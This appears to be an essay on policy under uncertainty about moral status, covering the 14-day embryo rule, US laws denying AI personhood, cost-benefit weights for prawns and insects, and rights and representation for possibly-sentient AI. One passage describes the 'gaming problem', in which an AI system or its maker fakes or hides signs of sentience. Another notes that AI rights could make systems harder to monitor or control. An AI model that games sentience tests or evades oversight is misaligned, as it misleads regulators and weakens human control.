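The limit comes from a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984, six years after the birth of the first IVF baby. Some people believed that an embryo was already a person, while others believed it was a cluster of cells that could help infertile couples. No experiment could show who was right. The committee gave the embryo a "special status". Parliament turned that status into legal restrictions in 1990, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research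 limit to 28 days*.

Warnock thought embryo research needed a limit that nobody could misread, and "everyone can count up to 14", as she put it in a remark quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). She admitted that the number was arbitrary, though the committee had not chosen it at random. A rule that research must stop when the embryo acquires moral status would have left each laboratory to decide for itself when that happens.

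The rule makes little sense as a precaution about sentience. Birch treats human fetuses as sentience candidates from the start of the second trimester, more than two months after fertilisation, and says that a much longer limit would be proportionate if the only aim were to avoid research on sentience candidates. He adds that the dispute has little to do with sentience. People who think human life has full moral status from conception will object to the research even if they accept that a three-week-old embryo feels nothing.

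The 14-day limit on embryo research was a compromise on policy that did not address people's reasons, and those who opposed all embryo research had to tolerate it. It also barely restricted scientists for most of its history. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a UK ethics body, nobody could keep human embryos alive in culture for 14 days until recently. Researchers now destroy embryos on the fourteenth day because the law requires it.

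Pressure to change the law has grown as a result. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the UK regulator, has recommended extending the limit to 28 days. Bristows' *Human embryo research* reports that the Health Council of the Netherlands has recommended the same for Dutch law. Supporters hope to learn about miscarriage and congenital disorders by studying a period of development that scientists know very little about. The UK regulator considered objections from people who reject all embryo research and from others who want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before asking for extra time. Only Parliament can change the UK limit, and it had not done so by mid-2026.

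People who accepted 14 days as a moral boundary may feel cheated if it moves as soon as scientists reach it. The change is easier to justify for people who always saw the rule as a trade-off, because obeying it now means giving up more than it did in 1990. But the original compromise worked partly because people did not have to say whether they saw the rule as a moral boundary or a trade-off.

A limit counted in days is also hard to apply to the embryo-like structures that researchers can now grow from stem cells, because these have no day of fertilisation to count from. A structure grown for a week might resemble a much older embryo.

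### Declaring the answer

Several US states have passed or considered laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), published in The Regulatory Review in June, lists enacted laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and bills in six other states. Oklahoma's House had passed its bill by 94 votes to 2. Tennessee has probably enacted a law too. Rost counted its bill as pending, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed a personhood bill in April. Ohio's bill had not become law by mid-2026, when ungovr's *Ohio* (2026) listed only one AI statute in the state, about policies for schools.

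None of this legislation is based on an estimate of the probability that AI systems are or will be sentient. In some states the legislation was barely about AI. Washington's bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, and it bars personhood for AI along with weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. When someone asked the sponsor of Ohio's bill how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he replied that humans bear God's image.

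There is still a sensible case for refusing AI personhood. Supporters fear that a company could blame its software for harm the company caused, and SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* also reports this concern. Legal personhood also differs from moral status. Corporations are legal persons even though they feel nothing, and cruelty laws protect dogs, which are not legal persons. A state could therefore deny personhood to AI and later pass a welfare law for AI systems without contradicting itself.

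Bills in Ohio and Missouri go further. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient, a claim that could turn out to be false. It defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions. According to an article in News From The States, this could cover a memory implant in a patient's brain. A court would probably exclude the implant, but it would have more trouble excluding a faithful computer emulation of a crab's brain, which might well count as AI under this definition. The state would then have declared the emulation nonsentient regardless of what anyone discovered about it.

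Rost doesn't think any current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness. He objects that the statutes would have the same wording whether they were right or wrong, and that none of them includes a way to find out. He proposes that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a scientific body such as the US National Academies be able to trigger a review. He also worries that officials will treat the question as settled, and gives the example of a 1996 law that barred the use of federal health money for gun-control advocacy. Studies of gun violence remained legal, yet the money for them fell by 96 per cent.

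A legislature can repeal any of these laws, so Rost exaggerates when he writes that they close the question permanently. The gun example is also an imperfect comparison, as he partly concedes, because the AI bills don't restrict research money. But repeal requires somebody to put the matter on the agenda, and AI systems can't vote or lobby for themselves. Supporters of these bills would lose very little by adding an expiry date, because companies would remain liable for their software until then.

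The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that seeks legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June. The legal question is whether the legislature may take this decision away from the courts, so judges could strike down the law without deciding whether an AI system can feel.

### When the test is a poor proxy

The FDA could fix its detection rule because it had a rough formula connecting the amount of residue to the risk of cancer. Nobody has a comparable formula connecting the number of criteria an animal meets to the probability that it is sentient. If a test for sentience is wrong, there may be no result that reveals the mistake.

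Suppose a ministry required stunning only for species shown to meet at least five of the eight criteria. A prawn species that scientists had tested for only three would not qualify, even if further tests would show that it met all eight. Prawn farmers would then have a good reason not to fund the missing experiments. Protecting the whole group avoids this problem by applying the evidence on crabs to their relatives, but it may cover some animals that feel nothing.

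A test for sentience in AI can change the behaviour it measures, because a system or its designer may learn which features count as signs of sentience and produce them for that reason. Birch calls this the gaming problem. A company could train its chatbot to complain of pain so that it seems sentient, or train the complaints away to avoid regulation. Birch recommends giving less weight to any sign that may have been gamed. That is sound advice, but it brings back some of the judgement that a simple test was supposed to remove. An inspector can count days or look for a residue without knowing anyone's motives, but to decide whether a chatbot's complaint was evidence, she would have to ask how the company had trained it.

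## Can cost-benefit analysis settle the matter?

A law that lists the animals it covers still leaves open how much anyone should spend on them. Economists usually answer such questions with cost-benefit analysis, which means putting every effect of a policy into one unit, normally money, and comparing the totals. To include a being whose moral status is in doubt, an analyst can multiply four numbers:

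expected benefit = probability of moral status × weight relative to a human × value of the same relief to a human × number of beings affected

Suppose stunning costs a penny per prawn and a processing plant kills a million prawns a year. Assume for now that sentience is enough for moral status, so that Ben's probability is 0.10. If he thinks that a prawn's pain counts for a twentieth of similar human pain, and that sparing a person the same few minutes of pain would be worth £4, he gets

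0.10 × 0.05 × £4 × 1,000,000 = £20,000

Stunning costs the plant £10,000, so Ben should support it. The prawn's expected weight is the first two numbers multiplied together, here 0.005. The number of prawns doesn't affect the verdict here, because the cost rises with it. It would matter if the plant had to rent a machine for £10,000 a year whatever its output. The machine would be worth the rent at this plant but not at one that killed 100,000 prawns.

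### Expected weight or full weight?

The precautionary rule from Sebo's book would instead count prawns in full once their probability of sentience passed some threshold. This can misdirect help when money is short. Suppose a ministry can afford to spare either 100,000 prawns or 50,000 crabs from the same pain, and Cora thinks prawns are 1 per cent likely to be sentient and crabs 50 per cent likely. If both count in full, the rule favours sparing the prawns because there are more of them. But the prawns' expected weight is 1,000 and the crabs' is 25,000, so weighting by probability favours sparing the crabs, which is surely what Cora should want.

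Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong add that some possible harms rule each other out. An animal that dies today cannot suffer next week, so nobody can consistently assume that every possible harm will happen.

The precautionary rule is more attractive when people have no probabilities they trust, but rough ranges are often enough for cost-benefit analysis. If the whole panel agreed that sparing a sentient prawn this death was worth £2, spending a penny to stun each prawn would be justified at any probability of sentience from Cora's 1 per cent to Ada's 60 per cent.

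Under expected weight, Ben gives prawns a tenth of the concern they are due if they feel pain, and too much if they don't. The usual defence of such averaging, that the errors cancel out over many cases, doesn't apply to a million prawns, because probably either all of them can feel pain or none can. The errors could cancel only across many different kinds of being, and perhaps not even then if they all come from one mistaken theory of consciousness. Expected weight still seems the better default, because it directs money to beings that are more likely to be sentient.

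### Finding the disagreement

A person's break-even value is the cost of stunning divided by their credence that prawns are sentient. It is the least that the relief must be worth, if prawns are sentient, to justify stunning. At a penny per prawn, the break-even value is about 1.7p for Ada, 10p for Ben and £1 for Cora. If they also allow for their doubts about whether sentience is enough for moral status, the figures rise to 3.3p, 11p and £1.11.

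The panel can work out the break-even values before anyone puts a price on prawn pain. Each member can then compare those values with their own estimate of what the relief would be worth. The table's second column of figures is invented, and the table is again based on the assumption that sentience is enough for moral status.

| | Break-even value | Member's own value | Stun? | What would change the answer |
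|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1.7p | 0.5p | no | a higher value on prawn pain |
| Ben | 10p | 20p | yes | a credence below 5% |
| Cora | £1 | 50p | no | a credence above 2% |

Ada and Cora both oppose stunning, Cora because she thinks prawns are unlikely to be sentient and Ada because she puts little value on sparing them pain. In the experiment described earlier, a result four times as likely if prawns are sentient would raise Cora's credence to 4 per cent and lower her break-even value to 26p, so she would change her vote. No experiment could change Ada's vote, because even if she were certain that prawns feel pain, she would be paying a penny for something she values at half a penny. A panel that saw only the votes might fund research in the hope of persuading Ada.

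Governments already do part of this calculation. Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, report that officials in the EU, the UK and Germany regularly calculate the cost of farm welfare rules per animal. They point out that this figure doesn't show whether the benefit exceeds the cost. Dividing it by a range of probabilities that the animal has moral status would at least show ministers how large they would have to believe the benefit to the animal is, if it does have moral status, to justify the rule.

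### What people would pay

To go further, an analyst has to put a price on the relief. Dusel and Wieck reviewed 73 publications and sorted the methods by whose point of view they take. If fewer pigs go lame, farmers spend less on vets and some of the public are glad that pigs live better. Economists can estimate both effects from costs and from what people are willing to pay, but the pigs' own gain is separate from both.

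Willingness to pay is an unreliable measure even of human concern. Dusel and Wieck describe a "citizen-consumer gap", in which shoppers generally pay less extra for higher-welfare products than people say in studies that they would. If people said in a survey that they would pay 3p more for a stunned prawn but paid only 0.5p more in the shop, stunning would pass on the first figure and fail on the second. Willingness to pay also depends on what people happen to know and care about. If nobody thinks about how prawns die, nobody will be willing to pay for a better death, however much suffering it would spare the prawns.

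Cost-benefit analysis can also count doubt twice. A shopper who thinks prawns probably feel nothing will pay less to have them stunned, so her price already reflects her doubt. An analyst who then multiplied that price by the probability that prawns are sentient would discount for doubt a second time.

### What the change is worth to the animal

Animals can't pay for improvements to their lives, so some economists try to estimate what an improvement is worth to the animal and convert the result into human terms. Dusel and Wieck describe how Budolfson and colleagues, and Espinosa and Treich, do this in two steps. These researchers first rate the animal's condition on a scale, for example by using experts' judgements of how far a type of farm violates the "five freedoms", which include freedom from hunger and from pain. They then adjust the rating according to how many neurons the animal has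 compared with a human.

Suppose a hen has three-thousandths as many neurons as a human in the relevant part of the brain, larger cages improve her year by a quarter of the full scale, and officials value a year of healthy human life at £50,000. The cages are then worth 0.003 × 0.25 × £50,000 = £37.50 per hen per year. The neuron ratio is the weakest of these numbers, because a brain may use many of its neurons for tasks that have little to do with feeling. Dusel and Wieck note that even researchers who use neuron counts admit major deficits and regard the calculations mainly as a proof of principle.

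Rethink Priorities used a broader method to estimate animals' welfare ranges. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can experience, compared with the same difference for a human. Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's pain directly, so the researchers considered what pleasure and pain might be for, such as learning or comparing options. They then searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for more than 100 traits that might indicate how intense those feelings could be, and combined the results using several models.

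They also adjusted the estimates for the probability of sentience and for the possibility that some animals experience more in each second than humans do. As rough evidence of this possibility, they used the speed at which a flickering light starts to look steady to the animal. The table gives some of the results, with a human set at 1.

| Animal | Median | Range from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
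| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The chicken's 0.332 compares how intense a chicken's and a person's experiences can be at a given moment, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. An analyst still has to multiply it by how much of that range a policy affects and for how long. But if the hen calculation used 0.332 instead of 0.003, the larger cages would be worth £4,150 per hen, more than a hundred times the original figure.

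Suppose stunning spares a prawn ten minutes at the bottom of its range. At £50,000 a year, ten minutes comes to 95p for a human, and multiplying by the median shrimp weight of 0.031 gives 2.9p, which is above the one-penny cost. Multiplying by Ben's 0.10 as well would be a mistake, because the weight already includes a probability of sentience.

An expected value calculation also uses the mean, which can be far from the median. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives shrimp a mean of 0.19 and a median of 0.029 in one version of its estimates. With the mean, stunning is worth 18p per prawn. The mean is so much higher because the models assign some probability to shrimp feeling more intensely than people do.

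The 95p figure should worry anyone who uses this method, because it implies that sparing a person ten minutes of the worst possible suffering is worth less than a pound. The figure is low because Rethink Priorities assumes, for simplicity, that the worst human state is only as bad as ordinary good health is good. If people would pay £95 to avoid those ten minutes, and a prawn's weight stayed at 0.031, stunning would be worth £2.95. So one assumption about how bad human agony is, which has nothing to do with prawns, can change the answer a hundredfold.

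### How far to trust the weights

Rethink Priorities calls its estimates placeholders, and they rest on two philosophical assumptions: that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them. The researchers think dropping the first might lower the animals' figures by about two-thirds, but not by much more. The effect of dropping the second is harder to quantify. Dusel and Wieck cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan's example of a drowning mouse and a drowning human with the same interests at stake. Kagan finds it very counterintuitive to toss a coin to decide which to save.

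Brobin (2026) objects to the method in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, even granting its assumptions. A species can score low merely because nobody has studied it. The models record traits only as present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos both count as social. Using 5,000 traits would probably have shifted the results towards cognitively sophisticated animals, which are likely to have more of the narrowly defined traits.

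Bob Fischer, who led the project, agreed with all these limitations but replied that correcting them would push the numbers in different directions, since more research on neglected species would raise some figures and grading traits by degree would lower others. He called the models toys that nobody should trust on their own, and added that the alternatives deserve low confidence too. He also explained that the models are meant to avoid assuming any difference between species that the researchers can't justify. That puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that prawns feel less than people. A legislator who instead put the burden on those who claim that prawns feel as much as people could get much smaller weights from the same studies.

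The weights are also not enough to assess a policy that changes how many animals exist. Kuruc and McFadden (2023), in *Monetizing the externalities of animal agriculture*, find that the most consequential ethical number in their model is how a factory-farmed life compares with never existing. The panel can avoid this question for stunning, which leaves the number of prawns roughly the same, but not for a ban. On this kind of accounting, having fewer farmed prawns counts as a loss if their lives are worth living and as a gain if their lives are miserable.

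### When the numbers are very large

A group whose members each get little weight can still dominate a cost-benefit calculation if the group is large enough. The economists Leitzel and Shaikh, whose work Sentient Media describes, did not do the calculation for US farms, but they speculate that current conditions there would fail a classic cost-benefit test because at least eight billion animals a year live in them.

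With insects, the result is more extreme, even if the earlier supposition that each has a millionth of a human's sentience is only 10 per cent likely to be true. Their expected weight is then

10<sup>19</sup> × 0.10 × 0.000001 = 10<sup>12</sup>

or a trillion humans. About eight billion people are alive, so the insects outweigh humanity by more than a hundred to one. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use these figures to imagine a citizens' panel with seats in proportion to expected weight, where insects would have about a hundred representatives for every human one. The assumptions are modest by some standards. With Rethink Priorities' median for silkworms, the ratio would be about 2.5 million to one.

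One response is to limit the combined weight of all insects. Suppose a society sets the limit at the weight of a billion humans. Without the limit, the insects' total would equal that of a trillion humans, so a policy that spared half of them all pain would leave the capped total unchanged and count for nothing. A limit that took effect gradually would give the policy some value, but each insect would still count for less simply because so many others exist. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each insect's interests count for its own sake.

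According to Dusel and Wieck, Budolfson and colleagues' framework also includes a fixed discount for each species, called a "pure species (or political) discount factor". This discount would have to shrink insects' interests by a further factor of 125 to make their total equal to humanity's. If the number of insects doubled, the discount would have to double as well, and it is hard to think of a reason for that except dislike of the conclusion that insects' interests outweigh ours.

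Monton's proposal to ignore very small probabilities doesn't help with insects, because 10 per cent is not small. Their total stays above humanity's until the probability falls below 0.08 per cent, or about one in 1,250. The proposal works better for microbes, which are far more numerous and far less likely to feel anything. Sebo calls that version of the problem "Pascal's bugging". The forum post *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* argues that, on Rethink Priorities' assumptions, effects on microorganisms exceed those on nematode worms, which in turn exceed those on people. The post interprets Fischer as thinking that the method doesn't apply to creatures as simple as silkworms or simpler. That may be right, since a list of mental traits is probably a poor guide to an organism that has almost none of them. But the reason for excluding these creatures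 has to be independent of the unwelcome total, because otherwise the exclusion is just another limit imposed to avoid that total.

Sebo largely accepts the result in principle. He calls it the "rebugnant conclusion", after the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" about huge populations with lives barely worth living. He thinks that if ants would have more total pleasure than humans, all else being equal, we should choose the ants. But he gives practical reasons for not acting on this now. So many insects die young that their lives may not be good on balance. People also know better how to help one another than how to help insects, and they must look after themselves to be able to help anyone else.

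Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that these reasons are more convenient than his principles allow, but they disagree about what to conclude. One is tempted to accept that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather give up or qualify whatever principles lead to that conclusion. Rethink Priorities warns against blaming only the animal weights for a surprising recommendation, which also depends on many other assumptions that could be wrong.

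The problem seems more serious for cost-benefit analysis as a complete theory of what matters than for most decisions about particular animals. A ministry that gives insects a huge total weight still doesn't know what would make them better off. Razing a city might save the insects that die there every year, but nobody knows whether it would leave more insects with good lives or more with bad ones. In the stunning case, the number of prawns cancels out. Large numbers cause the most trouble when a policy has a fixed cost and is known to help or harm a vast population. Suppose a pesticide rule costs £1 billion and spares 10<sup>15</sup> insects a painful death. On the assumptions above, those insects weigh as much as 100 million people, so the rule is worth its cost if sparing one person such a death is worth more than £10, and anyone who would still reject it has to say which number is wrong.

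### Does a common currency hide value judgements?

Cost-benefit analysis can also use units other than money. Some economists want governments to use the well-being-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which combines how well people's lives go with how long they last. It is modelled on the quality-adjusted life year, which health economists use to compare treatments. Birch rejects the proposal to choose precautions for possibly sentient beings solely by which would produce the most expected WELLBYs.

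Birch's main objection applies even to policies that affect only people. Whoever constructs the measure has to define well-being. If experts define it as pleasant and unpleasant experience, they build in a form of utilitarianism that many people reasonably reject, and so impose their own values on everyone else. Researchers also measure human well-being largely through questionnaires, which animals such as prawns can't answer. Finally, Birch sees no good basis for an exchange rate between species. He asks whether a dog's WELLBY should count the same as a human's or seven times as much, since dogs may in some sense live faster.

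Birch draws on Thoma's *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Public Policy* (2021), which argues that combining different effects into one measure means settling many moral questions on which reasonable people disagree. Thoma adds that a single measure limits how far an analyst can take account of who gains and who loses, even if the worse off are given extra weight. For example, a cost of a penny per prawn may come to the same total whether it is a trivial expense spread over millions of shoppers or closes the only three farms in a fishing town.

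The standard reply is that a society makes these trade-offs anyway. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* argues that people who avoid explicit comparisons still make them, but without examining them. If the prawn panel refuses to spend 1p on stunning, and its average credence in sentience is 24 per cent, then it is acting as if the relief, if prawns are sentient, were worth no more than about 4p. In an essay on the dangers of quantification, the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita still calls quantification essential, because it forces people to confront trade-offs and gives critics definite numbers to contest.

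One of Birch's own examples supports this reply. In March 2020, scientific advisers told the UK government to close schools to keep intensive care units from being overwhelmed. Birch objects that they had implicitly decided how to weigh harm to children against harm to vulnerable patients, and that nobody had scrutinised the weighting. But the advice he quotes did not measure the two harms on a common scale. The advisers called closure "the only viable strategy at the current time". If they had published a calculation, parents could have seen what value they put on a term of school and challenged it.

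The reply doesn't work for everyone, though. Someone who thinks it wrong to boil a live animal, whatever the savings, denies that prawn pain has a price, so an analyst who infers even a very high one from her vote misdescribes her view. A legislator who rejects stunning because he thinks the state shouldn't regulate kitchens hasn't priced prawn pain either. The implied figure of 4p is informative only about people who were weighing costs against benefits.

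In Birch's scheme, experts can present the results of these calculations to a citizens' panel that is judging whether a precaution does enough and whether it is more burdensome than necessary, but he objects to using them to settle conflicts of value. That role seems right for them, provided the experts show the verdict under several weights and credences instead of a single total. For the prawn panel, a short table could show that the benefits of stunning exceed its costs at the median and mean shrimp weights but not at the 5th percentile, with the assumption about the worst human pain stated beside it. Ada could then tell the others which numbers she rejects.

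## Can rights and representation be scaled to the probability?

Cost-benefit analysis can weight a being's interests by the probability that it has moral status. Legal rights are harder to scale this way, because a law usually either forbids killing someone or allows it. Schwitzgebel, in *Debatable AI Persons*, imagines AI systems with a 15 per cent chance of being persons, that is, of deserving the same moral consideration as humans. He compares five ways the law could treat them.

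| Option | Rescue in an emergency | Killing one | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rights | any human first | the owner may do it | none |
| Full rights | two before one human | murder | full |
| Animal-like rights | any human first | needs a good reason | none |
| Credence-weighted rights | seven before one human | 15% of the usual penalty | 15% of a vote |
| Patchy rights | no right to rescue | murder | probably none |

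The law currently gives AI systems no rights, since they are property. Humans lose nothing by this, but if the systems are persons, Schwitzgebel considers such treatment the moral equivalent of slavery and murder. Full rights would avoid this risk but require very large sacrifices from humans. A rescuer would have to let a human die to save two systems that are probably ordinary machines. The systems could also vote, change jobs, reproduce and grow rich from financial trading. If their goals threatened humanity, their rights to privacy and freedom would make them harder to monitor or control.

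Animal-like rights would require a good reason for deleting a system and would forbid abusing one for fun. In California, where Schwitzgebel lives, wrongly killing a dog can lead to prison but is a much lesser crime than murder. Such rules would be a small burden on humans, but only because humans would sacrifice the systems whenever the burden grew. If the systems are persons, humans could still enslave and kill them for convenience.

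Under credence-weighted rights, a system with a 15 per cent probability of having human moral status, which Schwitzgebel calls Billy, would get 15 per cent of a human's weight. Seven Billies count as 7 × 0.15 = 1.05 humans and six count as 0.90, so a rescuer should save seven Billies before one human, but one human before six Billies. Billy might pay an 85 per cent tax on his income. Rights such as free speech and reproduction are harder to divide, so the Billies might draw lots for them.

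Giving Billy 15 per cent of a person's weight, to match the probability that Billy is a person, is ordinary expected-value reasoning in a single rescue. It is stranger as a permanent legal status, because Billy either is a person or isn't, so 15 per cent of a person's rights is certain to be wrong. Large numbers of Billies could still sway elections, since a million of them would have as many votes as 150,000 people. The scheme also needs a precise probability, which nobody could justify. Lowering it from 15 to 14 per cent would raise the number of Billies needed to outweigh one human in a rescue from seven to eight.

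### Penalties that fail to deter

Scaled penalties can also leave cheating profitable, because the fine shrinks with the probability that the victim is a person but the cheat's gain doesn't. Suppose the fine for cheating a human out of £100 is £500. If courts scale it to 15 per cent for Billy, the fine is £75, and someone who cheats him out of £100 and keeps the money is still £25 ahead. To remove the profit, the full fine would have to be more than 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7, times the gain. If the police caught only half of all cheats, it would have to be more than 13 times the gain.

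Schwitzgebel concludes that at least the law on compensation for wrongs could not use a simple percentage. A court could make the person who cheated Billy return the whole £100 and scale only the punishment. But Billy would then have a full right to his money back, which is already a step towards patchy rights.

### Full rights in some areas

Under patchy rights, a being has full rights in some areas of life and none in others. Billy might have full rights to speech, travel and protection against robbery, assault and murder, but no right to reproduction or privacy. Officials could pause or modify him in many more circumstances than they could detain a human adult, though only through a formal process.

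Schwitzgebel prefers this to scaling for two reasons. Courts already know how to apply a full right, whereas 15 per cent of a right to free speech would need a new body of law. Legislators can also compare the burden each right would place on humans with the harm to Billy of not having it.

That comparison resembles the K/H rule for precautions, in which the threshold is the burden of a precaution divided by the harm it would prevent. Suppose a ban on deleting Billy without a hearing would burden humans by 2 units and prevent a harm of 50 if he is a person. The threshold is 4 per cent, so Billy gets the full protection. If giving him a vote would burden humans by 30 units and denying it would harm him by 40, the threshold is 75 per cent and he gets no vote. Legislators no longer have to agree on 15 per cent, because anyone whose credence is between 4 and 75 per cent would support the protection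 and oppose the vote.

Legislators can't weigh each right in isolation, though. Giving AI systems the vote is much riskier if they can also copy themselves easily. Without property rights, they would depend entirely on other people's goodwill, which Schwitzgebel fears would turn into slavery in practice, but unlimited property could give them enormous power. He suggests capping their income and wealth at a comfortable middle-class level. A reader of his essay added that even AI systems with full moral status might need an unusual set of rights. Software that can run on many machines may have little need for bodily protection but still need a right to occasional access to hardware.

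If the systems are persons, giving them only some rights still makes them second-class citizens, and humans bear serious risks either way. Schwitzgebel therefore thinks it is better not to create such systems unless it is truly necessary. Not creating them avoids both the risk of oppressing them and the need to make sacrifices for them.

This advice is persuasive within limits, but developers would have to agree on which systems are debatable. A company whose directors put the chance of a system's personhood at one in a million would see no reason not to build it. The advice also doesn't help beings that already exist, such as wild crabs or unresponsive patients. Applied to farmed prawns, it would end prawn farming, an outcome that Ada, Ben and Cora all had reason to reject.

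### Seats for beings that may be sentient

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider scaling political representation as well. Perhaps, they suggest, a species' seats on a public panel should be proportional to

probability of sentience × degree of sentience × population

They offer this as a challenge to Birch's proposal that panels of citizens judge precautions, not as a worked-out reform. They expect human panels to favour human interests and find nothing in Birch's principles that obviously justifies giving humans so much more than their share.

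Suppose a fishing district has 100,000 people and 100 million farmed prawns, and that a prawn, if sentient, has a thousandth of a human's capacity for feeling.

| Credence that prawns are sentient | Prawns' combined weight, in humans | Prawns' share of seats |
|---|---|---|
| Cora's, 0.01 | 1,000 | 1% |
| The panel's average, 0.24 | 24,000 | 19% |
| Ada's, 0.60 | 60,000 | 38% |

If the capacity were a hundredth of a human's instead, prawns would get 71 per cent of the seats at the average credence. Control of the district would then depend on a scientific disagreement, and everyone with a stake in the result would have a reason to skew their estimates.

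In a parliament for the whole world, the modest assumptions about insects used earlier would leave humans with one or two seats in 200. Giving insects seats is more radical than counting them in a cost-benefit analysis, where they matter only as far as a policy affects them. Under majority rule, a bloc with 99 per cent of the seats would also decide policies that have little to do with insects, such as pensions and school exams. Humans would still have to fill the insects' seats, so control would pass to whoever appointed the insects' spokespeople. AI systems might speak for themselves, but their makers could increase their share of seats by making more copies. If a company ran 100 million copies of a system with a human's capacity for feeling and a 15 per cent chance of sentience, the copies would be due as many seats as 15 million people.

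One defence of human control is that humans have more sophisticated minds. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that future AI systems might have even more sophisticated minds, and that it looks self-serving to draw the decisive line just below ourselves and no other line above us. A better defence may be that voting does more than register interests, because it lets voters say what they want and remove representatives who serve them badly. Young children have full moral status but no vote, so denying insects a vote doesn't mean that their interests count for nothing.

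Guardians and reserved seats are weaker forms of representation. A guardian could speak for prawns and perhaps take a case to court, but would have no vote. The UK's Animal Sentience Committee has a somewhat similar advisory role. A reserved seat carries a vote, but legislators fix the number of seats in advance. Suppose a 101-seat assembly reserves five seats for animals. If all five members support a rule requiring stunning before slaughter, the rule needs 46 votes from the other 96 members. If those 96 voted alone, it would need 49. The reserved seats therefore change the outcome only when the other members are almost evenly divided.

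Neither a guardian nor a reserved seat requires an agreed probability. But a guardian's job is to argue as if prawns are sentient, so the assembly must still decide how far to discount her arguments. A guardian seems the better choice for most animals, since a reserved seat would usually carry a vote on matters unrelated to them. Birch would let a citizens' panel choose to add representatives for animals or AI, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect this to be a partial remedy at best.

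### A parliament of moral views

An assembly can also give seats to moral views instead of to beings. Bostrom (2009) suggested this in *Moral uncertainty* for one person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. In an imaginary parliament, each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. If the person has 10 per cent credence in the view that insects outweigh humanity, that view gets 10 per cent of the delegates, however many insects there are.

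*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem that such a parliament is meant to avoid. A firefighting robot can help one person in a burning room or break into another room, which has an even chance of containing four people. Under a utilitarian theory, which has 99 per cent of the credence, these options score −2 and −1. Under a duty-based theory, which has 1 per cent, they score −1,000 and −10,000. The weighted totals are −11.98 and −100.99, so the robot helps the one person, as the duty-based theory recommends, because that theory's numbers are so much larger. In a parliament, that theory would have one delegate in a hundred.

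The delegates need a reason to compromise, since under ordinary majority voting a bloc of 60 could ignore the other 40. Bostrom therefore has them act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The bloc of 60 then expects a 40% chance of losing, so it can gain from a deal. The option with the most votes actually always wins, but the delegates don't know that.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) applies the method to a woman called Kira, who is ordering dinner. She divides her credence among four views that disagree about which animals matter.

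| View | Credence | Permissible dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters too | 30% | linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | linguine or curry |

Kira would order the pie if she followed her favourite theory, or the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, since she gives it a 50 per cent chance. She gives the curry only a 30 per cent chance of being permissible, but Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose it, because it is the only dish that no delegate strongly opposes.

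### Bargaining across issues

Delegates have more to trade when they decide several issues together. Suppose 60 delegates put medical research first and 40 put animals first. They must decide whether to require stunning for prawns and whether to allow research on larger brain organoids. The points show how much each side cares about getting its way.

| Issue | Research side (60 delegates) | Animal side (40 delegates) |
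|---|---|---|
| Stunning | against, 1 point | for, 10 points |
| Organoid research | for, 10 points | against, 1 point |

If the delegates decide each issue by a separate majority vote, the research side wins both and gets 11 points, and the animal side gets nothing. A deal that requires stunning and allows the research would give each side 10 points. Whether the research side accepts it depends on what happens if the talks fail.

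| If there is no deal | Research side gets | Animal side gets | Do both prefer the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority vote decides each issue | 11 | 0 | no |
| A lottery weighted by votes decides each issue | 6.6 | 4.4 | yes |
| Existing law stays (no stunning rule, no organoid research) | 1 | 1 | yes |

With the lottery, the research side expects 0.60 × 11 = 6.6 points. Even if the animal side had only 10 delegates, the research side would expect 0.90 × 11 = 9.9 points, slightly less than the deal offers. A small minority can therefore win the issue it cares about most by conceding the other.

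Bargaining theorists call the outcome without a deal the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, acknowledge that it is unclear what this point should be for one person weighing several moral theories, since there is no real negotiation that could fail. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, suggest dividing the person's resources among the theories and using each share as its theory recommends. In their example, a donor gives equal credence to a theory that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Both theories rank spending all the money on malaria nets above this split, so the bargain is to fund the nets.

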